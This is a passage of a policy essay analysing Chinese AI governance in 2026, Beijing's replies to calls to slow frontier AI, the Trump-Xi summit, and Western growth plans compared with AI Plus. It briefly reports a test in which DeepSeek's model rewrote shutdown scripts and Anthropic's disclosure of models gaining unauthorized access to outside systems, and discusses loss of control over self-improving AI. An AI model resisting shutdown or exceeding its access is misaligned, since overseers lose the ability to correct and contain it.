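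China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants new checks: a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and faster legislation on AI research, development and use. Some of these could restrict Chinese developers, but he also wants more research on Chinese chips and software, which would help them.

Officials rarely explain their reasoning in full, but their speeches and the commentaries on those speeches together contain four arguments, each with its own premises.

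### Safety makes speed possible

Ding's comparison depends on three premises: people and companies adopt AI faster when they trust it, safety measures build that trust by catching faults before they do serious damage, and those measures save more time than they take. A Xinhua commentary on Xi's speech makes the same case, describing "fast" and "steady" as supporting each other and denying that safety shackles AI.

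For ordinary products, this is a good argument. A hospital that has seen one diagnostic system fail may refuse later ones, so a test that delays the first system by a month could speed up adoption overall.

The argument for fast adoption fails when a harm is severe and irreversible. Suppose that a quick launch brings a gain worth 100 and carries a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. If officials can stop the fault after a loss of 50, the expected loss is 0.5, and launching quickly makes sense. If they can't stop it and the loss is 100,000, the expected loss is 1,000, ten times the gain. Safety measures that work only after the harm is done don't reduce that loss, so officials would have to launch more slowly or not at all. Comparing safety measures to a car's brakes leaves out that choice.

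Some in Beijing would reply that the state can always shut AI down in time, a confidence that The Straits Times describes. That might work for a model in a Chinese data centre if somebody noticed the problem early enough, but it would not work for open-weight models that people have already copied abroad. Xi encouraged open source in the same speech in which he asked for human control. Schaefer points out that releasing such models becomes more dangerous as they become more powerful.

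A better reply is that good brakes include the power to block a model's release. Schaefer expects China to test models' abilities more thoroughly before release and to tighten the rules on what companies may release. Those steps would answer the objection, but officials would have to concede that safety sometimes means moving more slowly.

### Falling behind is itself a danger

Xi's instruction to face up to gaps and much of Chen's essay rely on a different argument. It holds that AI will decide much of a country's economic and military strength, and that rivals will use any lead they gain, as Washington has done with advanced chips. Rivals would not slow down if China did, so being behind is more dangerous than moving too fast. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety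 fears?* (2026).

Americans reason in the same way. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. If both governments argue like this, each one's haste confirms the other's fears, and both may end up taking risks that neither wanted, in the disorderly race Ding warned about.

The argument is also a stronger reason to build chips, defend networks and study frontier models than to put AI agents into 90 percent of a loosely defined group by 2030. Agents in phones do not protect a power grid from Claude Mythos, and each badly secured agent gives attackers another way in.

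A defender could fairly answer that wide use funds research and gives companies practical experience, and that a country in second place cannot set the pace alone. These are reasons for China not to slow down on its own, but they don't rule out an agreement to slow down together. They also become weaker as China catches up. Huang and Wang estimate that Chinese systems are about six months behind American ones. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese decision-makers treated foundation model safety as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and have become more forward about it as the gap has narrowed. Lu is unsure whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

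### Rules should follow practice

Near the end of his speech, Xi quoted a classical saying that the wise change with the times and make rules to suit events. Zou applies this idea to AI, arguing that coordinating development and security takes continual adjustment, and that stricter rules don't always make AI safer, or looser ones more dangerous. For example, the tools for removing hidden labels from AI-generated content keep improving, so officials have to keep revising the labelling rule.

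The Supreme People's Court's guidance takes a similar approach. Judges will generally hold a party liable only if it was at fault, unless the law provides otherwise, and will consider how the AI system was used and how autonomous and transparent it was. Zou expects the meaning of these terms to emerge from cases.

This argument assumes that officials cannot foresee most harms, and that rules written too early would block good uses and miss real dangers. It also assumes that harms start small, that somebody notices them, and that the authorities then act in time. This second set of assumptions is weaker. Chen himself complains that law, ethics and governance frequently lag behind practice. Visible harms also get attention sooner than hidden ones. When Baidu's driverless taxis spread in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers alerted the leadership, but people probably won't protest against a model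 if nobody has noticed that it can help design a pathogen.

Some risks appear before a product is in use. Concordia AI found in a test that DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts, and developers can run such tests before they sell a product.

The Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* replies that China has taken the unusual step of writing rules and standards alongside innovation. The filing system supports this reply, but it also weakens the argument for waiting until practice reveals risks. If officials can test for political harms in advance, it is hard to see why they should wait when the risks are biological weapons or self-copying models.

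### Restraint by rich countries is unfair

At Davos, Ding said that innovation must not become "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people". Xi warned in Shanghai of "new historical injustice". The argument behind these phrases is that the countries that led earlier technological revolutions gained most from them and now want to limit others. On this view, poorer countries need AI to catch up, and restrictions on chips, models or the pace of development would keep them behind. The countries that have gained most should therefore bear more of the burden of caution.

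China is awkwardly placed to make this case because it is one of the two leading AI powers. Johanna Costigan writes in the DigiChina collection that its economic strength increasingly strains its claim to belong to the developing world. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. That is reasonable, but it concerns China's own standing more than the needs of Malawi or Nepal. A right to use AI is also different from a right to build ever more powerful models without limits. Farmers can benefit from storm warnings without any country developing AI that improves itself, and they would be among the victims if such an AI escaped control.

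Still, a government that rejects foreign demands for restraint may later restrain itself. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) draws a parallel with climate change. He thinks Chinese policymakers reached a turning point in the late 2000s and now sincerely believe that the danger is serious and that China should act. As evidence, he cites the costly shift away from coal, which China has in abundance, and the effort to cut emissions from steel and cement. He concludes that AI safety must also become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. The parallel is encouraging but imperfect, because cutting emissions gave China solar panels and electric cars to sell, and a developer would gain no such product by holding back a dangerous model.

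The four arguments are not fully consistent. Ding's comparison implies that safety doesn't reduce speed, while the other three start from the premise that it can and offer reasons for limiting the slowdown. Officials can use Ding's comparison to welcome a safety measure that helps business and any of the other arguments to resist one that doesn't.

### Control and speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the main Chinese debate over AI is between control and speed. Lee uses "control" to mean the Party's command of information, data and social order, and "speed" to mean the pace of both adoption and model development. Lee doubts that Chinese officials are mainly weighing safety against speed. In Lee's account, it is Americans who argue over how fast AI's abilities should grow compared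 with people's capacity to test and secure them.

A harmless chatbot that criticises the Party is a problem for political control but hardly for safety, whereas a model that can carry out a cyberattack for anyone who asks is a safety problem even if it avoids politics perfectly.

Lee's clearest evidence is Chen's essay, which begins with political security and warns that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen recommends stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, and more domestic technology, rather than slower development. Lee also finds the two aims divided within the bureaucracy, with the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favouring control and the NDRC and MIIT favouring speed. The division is only rough, because MIIT helped issue the labelling rules and the CAC supervises the committee that wrote the safety framework.

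Lee accepts that some Chinese scientists and officials worry about frontier risks, but thinks they have much less institutional power than either camp. Developers' most pressing fear is that a politically sensitive answer will endanger their business. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

Two other studies support parts of this reading. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the muted debate to "control, not consent", so the lack of public alarm does not show that people are content. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Chinese online media summarised four Western essays on superintelligence in urgent and credible terms, but often left out Party control and rivalry with the United States. Chinese readers can therefore learn that AI might escape human control, but have less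 chance to discuss who should control it.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at New America, is more willing to accept the official concern about loss of control as sincere. In the *Financial Times*, Sacks (2026) objects to the common Western story that American researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She says people use this story to block new safeguards in the United States. She agrees that Party control is central, and also quotes Chen's essay, but she points to a September report on frontier risks that is linked to the CAC. The report covers dangers ranging from attacks on energy and hospitals to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and it recommends evaluation before deployment. She writes that at first sight it could be mistaken for an American or European document.

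Sacks's other examples include the rules on AI companions and the court rulings in favor of workers who lost their jobs to AI. These show that Chinese regulation protects people as well as the Party, but they are weaker evidence of concern about loss of control over AI, since Lee could count both as protecting social order.

The two writers agree on most of the facts but differ over how much weight to give them. Lee's explanation fits the binding rules better, because the filing tests are strict about politics and have no category for loss of control. But Lee relies heavily on a security minister, and Xi, who outranks the minister, spoke of human control and did not mention political rumours. In 2024, an expert told the China Media Project that the leadership had already stopped treating AI governance mainly as the management of public opinion, which it could leave to the CAC, and had started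 treating it as a matter of national power. National power is a wider concern than control of information, but it is not the same as safety.

Sacks's case has grown stronger since the summer. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning is about AI's own goals, so it is hard to read as a coded reference to censorship. However, it may reflect only the journal's view, and even *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down.

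## Beijing's answer to calls to slow frontier AI in late 2026

When *Qiushi* published its warning, Chinese officials had spent two months answering a call to slow frontier AI. The head of an American company had made that call in an essay that also argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. The combination makes the Chinese replies harder to interpret than they seem.

Slowing frontier AI would not require slowing AI Plus, because China could stop building stronger models and still put existing ones into factories.

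### The exchange of September 2026

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, said the letter did not specify how to do this.

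Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work to prevent risks could keep up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly backed him.

Amodei also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead.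 Yet he accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Anthropic had written in an earlier paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their advantage.

The state-run Global Times replied first, in a 13 September editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

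Amodei had warned about both AI and China, and BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) takes Guo's "fearmongering" to refer to the warning about China. The word is easy to misread as a dismissal of AI risk. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, later wrote that the ministry had dismissed the slowdown proposals themselves as fearmongering, but Guo took no position on slowing down in the remarks that the press quoted.

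State media were more suspicious of Amodei's motives. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while using limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) concluded that the executives' real aim was to keep their hold on the market, since their companies were adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

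A commercial motive is a reason to examine a proposal carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and the Global Times did not deny the danger. Chen argued in the newspaper that no "winner" of the race could escape AI's risks. He cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems in four incidents during security tests, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its threshold for critical cyber capability. The newspaper accepted this evidence from American companies but rejected an American proposal for addressing the problem. The experts it quoted wanted the major powers to coordinate instead, but they did not explain what the powers should agree to do.

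### The Washington summit

Trump did not want a slowdown either. On the day Guo spoke, Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He was therefore not going to ask Xi to slow down when Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September.

Officials had been preparing for a narrower discussion since May, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to a government dialogue on AI. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks and had not yet decided which ministries would take part. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two sides to start with basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators saw the American interest in talks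 as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two countries notify each other about AI safety problems, according to The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026).

Xi said at the summit that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He added that AI should serve people's well-being, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. On words alone, this is good evidence for the reversal claim, but Xi did not propose any limit on the pace of development.

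The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the two sides had agreed only to discuss the notification mechanism, and quoted US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

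Neither government agreed to slow frontier AI. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take "aggressive action together".

The November dialogue has produced no known result. Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and by early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. These details come from a South China Morning Post report summarized in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). Trump's remark in Shenzhen about "joint guardrails" has not yet led to any known agreement.

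### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Altman published one of his own. Both said their companies had slowed some internal work. According to Faisal, Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei also proposed laws that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, let an American safety body block unsafe jumps, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

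Chinese experts responded two days later at a forum in Hong Kong, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another". He argued that regulators should make systems trustworthy and restrict only those that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

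Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He wanted to regulate AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and to make incident reporting mandatory.

The comparison with aviation supports more delay than Gong seems to want. Regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, which usually takes years, and they can ground a whole fleet after an accident. A similar rule for AI would look a lot like Amodei's waiting period. Gong called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force, and Amodei similarly wrote that the size of the risks depends on its builders' choices.

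Gao's exception matters more than his slogan because a system that rewrites its own goals is close to what Amodei fears. Gao and Amodei disagree about whether regulators can identify dangerous systems in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the panel, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If Xue is right, Gao's targeted restrictions would come too late for some of the systems he most wants to restrict. A general slowdown would give developers more time to test each model before training the next. Gao could reply that it would also delay many harmless systems to restrict a few dangerous ones.

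The speakers described as "Chinese leaders" in Kanchwala's headline were scientists and advisers, and none of them announced a policy. Still, Gao's view is close to the official position that innovation is the "first priority".

### What the refusal shows about slowing down

Amodei's September essay combined a request for safety with measures against China. A Chinese official who favoured a slowdown but resented the chip controls would have rejected the combination, and so would one who wanted faster development. Most of the September replies were about containment, so it's unclear from them which view Beijing holds.

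Gao's remarks are better evidence because he objected to restrictions on development itself. They suggest that at least one well-connected adviser would oppose a general slowdown even if the proposal didn't mention chips. But Gao was also responding to executives who still wanted their own country to lead.

Beijing's refusal is weak evidence against the reversal claim, because the US president gave the same answer in ruder terms. The refusal does count against the stronger view that Beijing is ready to give up speed for safety and is only waiting for the Americans to agree.

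An even-handed proposal would reveal more, but it is hard to design. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones, as Huang and Wang estimate, and both sides normally improve at the same speed.

| Arrangement | Effect on a six-month gap | Who has more reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Only American developers slow down, to half speed | China catches up after 12 months | Washington |
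| Both sides slow to half speed | The gap in ability stays the same, but China needs 12 months instead of 6 to reach today's American level | Beijing |
| Both sides stop at today's American level | China catches up after 6 months | Washington |

Any arrangement to slow frontier AI would favor either the United States or China. If both slow down equally, the leader stays ahead, while a common ceiling helps the country that is behind. American chip controls complicate this further because they already slow China down.

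The common ceiling would be the most informative offer about Beijing's motives because it would barely weaken China's position in its rivalry with the United States. If Beijing refused, the most likely reason would be that it opposes any limits on AI, though it might object only to foreign inspections of its laboratories. To be credible, the offer would have to come from a government ready to accept the same limit, and it could not depend on tighter chip controls.

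Neither government appears to have made such an offer. The July letter came closest. Its signatories wanted an international effort, but they addressed the letter to Washington and proposed no particular limit. China is not known to have replied. China's proposals for global governance would not limit how fast anyone may build stronger models.

Bessent's proposed notification system is a smaller test of the same kind. He is not known to have attached any demand about chips, and within a week China had agreed to a similar channel. This suggests that Beijing will accept an American safety proposal that doesn't restrict Chinese development. But a channel for reporting incidents would have almost no effect on growth, so the agreement doesn't show what Beijing would give up.

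### What Chinese laboratories are trying to build

If China cared only about diffusion, it would lose little by agreeing to slow frontier work, and its refusal would be mostly about chips or national pride. Chinese developers would lose much more from a slowdown if they are trying to build AGI.

Several leading developers say that AGI is their goal. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it. The remarks are better evidence than a press release because Liang was not addressing the public or foreign governments, though founders have reason to sound ambitious in front of investors. Thompson also notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Such a system might well fall under Gao's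 exception.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that other Chinese laboratories talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. Chorzempa acknowledges that he is unusual in taking these ambitions so seriously. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can rely on American work on alignment and security. That plan would be convenient for a company with few chips, but dangerous if the American work is unfinished or doesn't suit Chinese models.

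Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often expect software to improve itself in a sudden burst. People who expect slow progress have less reason to want to slow AI development. Qian suspects that each country's expectations reflect what it already has, which is factories in China and computing power in the United States.

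The government's aims are less clear than the companies'. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret each new event by asking whether AGI is close, but that China's political leaders have not concluded that it is. Developers can still pursue more ambitious goals than their government does.

Advanced chips matter both for building AGI and for using AI in factories. According to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In May 2025, Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business said that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in AI adoption. A developer who wants AGI and a planner who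 wants smarter factories would therefore both have rejected Amodei's proposal, whatever they thought of slowing down.

### Safety in parallel

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that Beijing has an obvious question: if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

In July, Sheehan had proposed an answer he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that each country should instead reduce the risks from its own AI, whatever the other does, because its own security requires it. Talks would help each side do that better. American researchers could share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape its operators' control, and Chinese officials could share their experience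 of registering models and writing technical standards.

Some of this knowledge would also help people build stronger models. Sheehan would share a method when it adds much more to safety than to capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Where the details are too sensitive to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

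The talks would also make each side less likely to assume the worst. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a real "prisoner's dilemma", in which each sees an advantage in racing whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither raced. American officials could not rely on a Chinese assurance on its own that developers test for a danger. But Sheehan argues that a long discussion often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem. He also doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the other. If he is right, both have less to fear from slowing down.

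Sheehan opposes letting China trade safety measures for looser chip controls. He argues that a government that acts on safety only as a concession will do it badly, and that the Americans should leave the talks if Chinese officials want only such a trade. This approach would separate safety talks from the chip dispute that dominated the replies to Amodei. It only partly addresses Lee's point, because Beijing could still refuse to cooperate while the controls remain.

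The proposal is realistic about what the two governments would accept in 2026, and the incident channel fits it well. Sheehan concedes that the proposal might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. It wouldn't require either country to slow down, and its benefits depend on researchers having useful tests to share. If Chorzempa is right that Chinese laboratories expect to borrow American safety work, those laboratories also have an interest in American developers taking enough time to do that work.

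## American, British and EU growth plans compared with AI Plus

The reversal claim compares China with Western governments, so AI Plus can be evidence against it only if those governments were doing something different. In 2025 the United States, Britain and the European Union all published plans to spread AI, and Britain's came seven months before AI Plus. All three plans put growth first. They differ from AI Plus, and from each other, in the dangers they mention and the laws that apply alongside them.

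### America's AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July, a month before AI Plus. Its first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) calls the plan's policy goals non-binding. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) as applying mainly to government rather than companies. The plan therefore has much the same legal force as a State Council opinion.

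The White House considers slow adoption, especially in large organisations, a bigger obstacle than a lack of good models, and wants a "try-first" culture in American industry. Its plan recommends sandboxes in which companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools. It would also require federal agencies to give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, as far as practicable. The plan sets no percentage target for adoption, but it calls for measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks, which would be more informative than a penetration rate.

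The American plan is blunter than AI Plus about regulation. The White House wants agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to limit some funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. The nearest equivalent in AI Plus is the request to "optimize" the filing system.

Yet the American plan is more explicit than AI Plus about extreme dangers. The White House warns that frontier models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. AI Plus does not mention such weapons. The White House also admits that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it recommends research on interpretability and control, largely so that the armed forces can rely on AI where lives are at stake. Government testers would evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their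 developers, which suggests a developer could decline.

The plan's firmest safety measure would require any institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on the institutions' assurances. Screening makes it harder to produce a pathogen designed with AI, whichever country's model was used.

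Neither AI Plus nor the American plan mentions AGI, although Kulacki wrote that the American plan treats international governance as an obstruction to "the singular pursuit of AGI". American developers pursue AGI anyway, so the omission of AGI from AI Plus is poor evidence of what Chinese developers are building. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, said that American laboratories are "chasing the prize" while China's government and laboratories are pursuing applications. If Edelman is right, putting growth first adds more frontier risk in the United States than in China, because American companies are trying hardest to build the strongest models.

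### Federal policy after the action plan

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) judged that California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

The next order dealt with a danger the administration took more seriously. Models such as Claude Mythos had exposed serious weaknesses in computer security, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want anything "to get in the way of that lead", Newsday reports.

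On 2 June he signed a narrower version, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
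3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that early access helps to protect critical infrastructure.

The order forbids using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the voluntary framework was ready.

The rejected draft allowed up to 90 days for review, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The cut from 90 days to 30 is the clearest case in federal policy of putting speed ahead of review, and Trump's remark makes the motive unusually plain. But review was voluntary under the draft too, and a shorter review has a security benefit, because banks and hospitals can start using the model to find their own weaknesses two months sooner.

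On 29 September, five days after Xi's visit, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". They agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, like the commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

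This may not last. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. After the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to expect more congressional oversight. It also advised them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Voluntary commitments carry more weight under such oversight, because investigators may later ask whether companies kept them.

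### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, the UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, led the work. The plan makes 50 recommendations for growing the AI industry and spreading its products. One of its three goals is to "push hard on cross-economy AI adoption", according to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Its first principle is that Britain should be "on the side of innovators" in everything it does, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*.

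The plan's best-known target is to expand the country's own AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. The government accepted this recommendation, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). There is no known percentage target for adoption.

*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) notes that the plan calls for a suitable regulatory framework and copyright reform but does not discuss possible AI legislation in detail. Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading* also quotes Clifford as writing that the government must be ready to "absorb some risk". He seems to mean mainly the risk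 of backing projects that fail, much like "fault tolerance" in AI Plus.

Britain's growth plan is only part of its AI policy. The country has also continued its safety work, and its AI Security Institute still tests frontier models, including Chinese ones.

### The EU's Apply AI Strategy

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, dated 8 October 2025, encourages companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve and weighing its benefits and risks. The Commission put about 1 billion euros towards measures in 11 areas, from healthcare and robotics to farming and culture. It also promised a Frontier AI Initiative to speed up European work on the most capable models. Unlike AI Plus and the American plan, the strategy discusses AGI by name.

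The Commission complained that only 13.5 percent of EU businesses used AI, but it set no target rate and instead plans an observatory to develop indicators. Measurement is as unsettled in the West as in China. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, put the share of American and European firms that have integrated AI into their work at 40 percent. The definitions are so loose that neither figure is much help in judging how far Europe trails China's 80 percent.

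In the EU strategy, safety appears mostly under the heading of trust. *Apply AI* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the strategy adds no new AI legislation. It relies on the existing AI Act, which by October 2025 had banned some uses of AI and placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission says uncertainty about the act slows adoption, and it promised guidelines, a help desk and an online tool for checking which duties apply. It also admitted that many member states had not yet set up the authorities meant to enforce the act.

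### The four plans side by side

| Plan | Main aim | Numerical adoption target | Place of safety in the plan | Binding safety duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus (August 2025) | AI throughout the economy and society by 2035 | Over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030 for new devices and agents | Last of 14 items; opacity, hallucinations and bias | None in the plan; filing for many public services |
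| United States (July 2025) | "Global dominance" in AI | None | Research on control; joint testing for weapons and cyber risks; DNA screening | None in the plan; state laws in California, Illinois and New York |
| Britain (January 2025) | Growth and better public services | None known; twentyfold computing capacity by 2030 | A "suitable" regulatory framework | None in the plan |
| EU (October 2025) | Wider business use, competitiveness and less dependence on foreign technology | None known | A section on trust and on complying with existing law | None new; the AI Act applies |

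AI Plus is the only one of the four plans with percentage targets for adoption. This slightly supports the critics, because officials with a target to meet have more reason to hurry. But it's unclear what the Chinese percentages measure, and a president can also create pressure by calling AI a race.

The Western plans also contain Ding Xuexiang's argument that good brakes let a driver go fast. The White House lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for reducing risk among the causes of slow adoption. Klaassen and McDonald go further, arguing that the West cannot deploy AI widely until independent testing and worker protections have earned the public's trust. They cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 percent in the United States and other Western democracies.

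If the argument about trust is sound, it applies more strongly to the West than to China. A Western government that cares only about growth still has a reason to adopt safety measures, because worried voters and workers will otherwise resist AI. Beijing faces less resistance, so it needs fewer safety measures to reach the same level of adoption. Any measures beyond those are slightly better evidence of real concern.

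### The argument from AI Plus, premise by premise

Critics who cite AI Plus against the reversal claim rarely spell out their reasoning. Written out in full, it would go roughly like this:

1. AI Plus is China's leading AI policy.
2. AI Plus ranks growth above safety.
3. A government whose leading AI policy ranks growth above safety cannot lead on safety.
4. Therefore, China does not lead on safety.

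The first premise is true of policy on using AI. The five-year plan calls for the full implementation of AI Plus, and no other Chinese AI programme involves so many ministries and provinces. But AI Plus is only part of Chinese AI policy, and a growth plan read alone can be very misleading. Someone who read only the Apply AI Strategy would see the EU urging everyone to use AI and proposing no new safety law. They would probably conclude that the EU cares little about safety, even though it has one of the strictest AI laws in the world.

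The second premise holds only in the mild sense of "development-first", because the plan never makes the two aims conflict.

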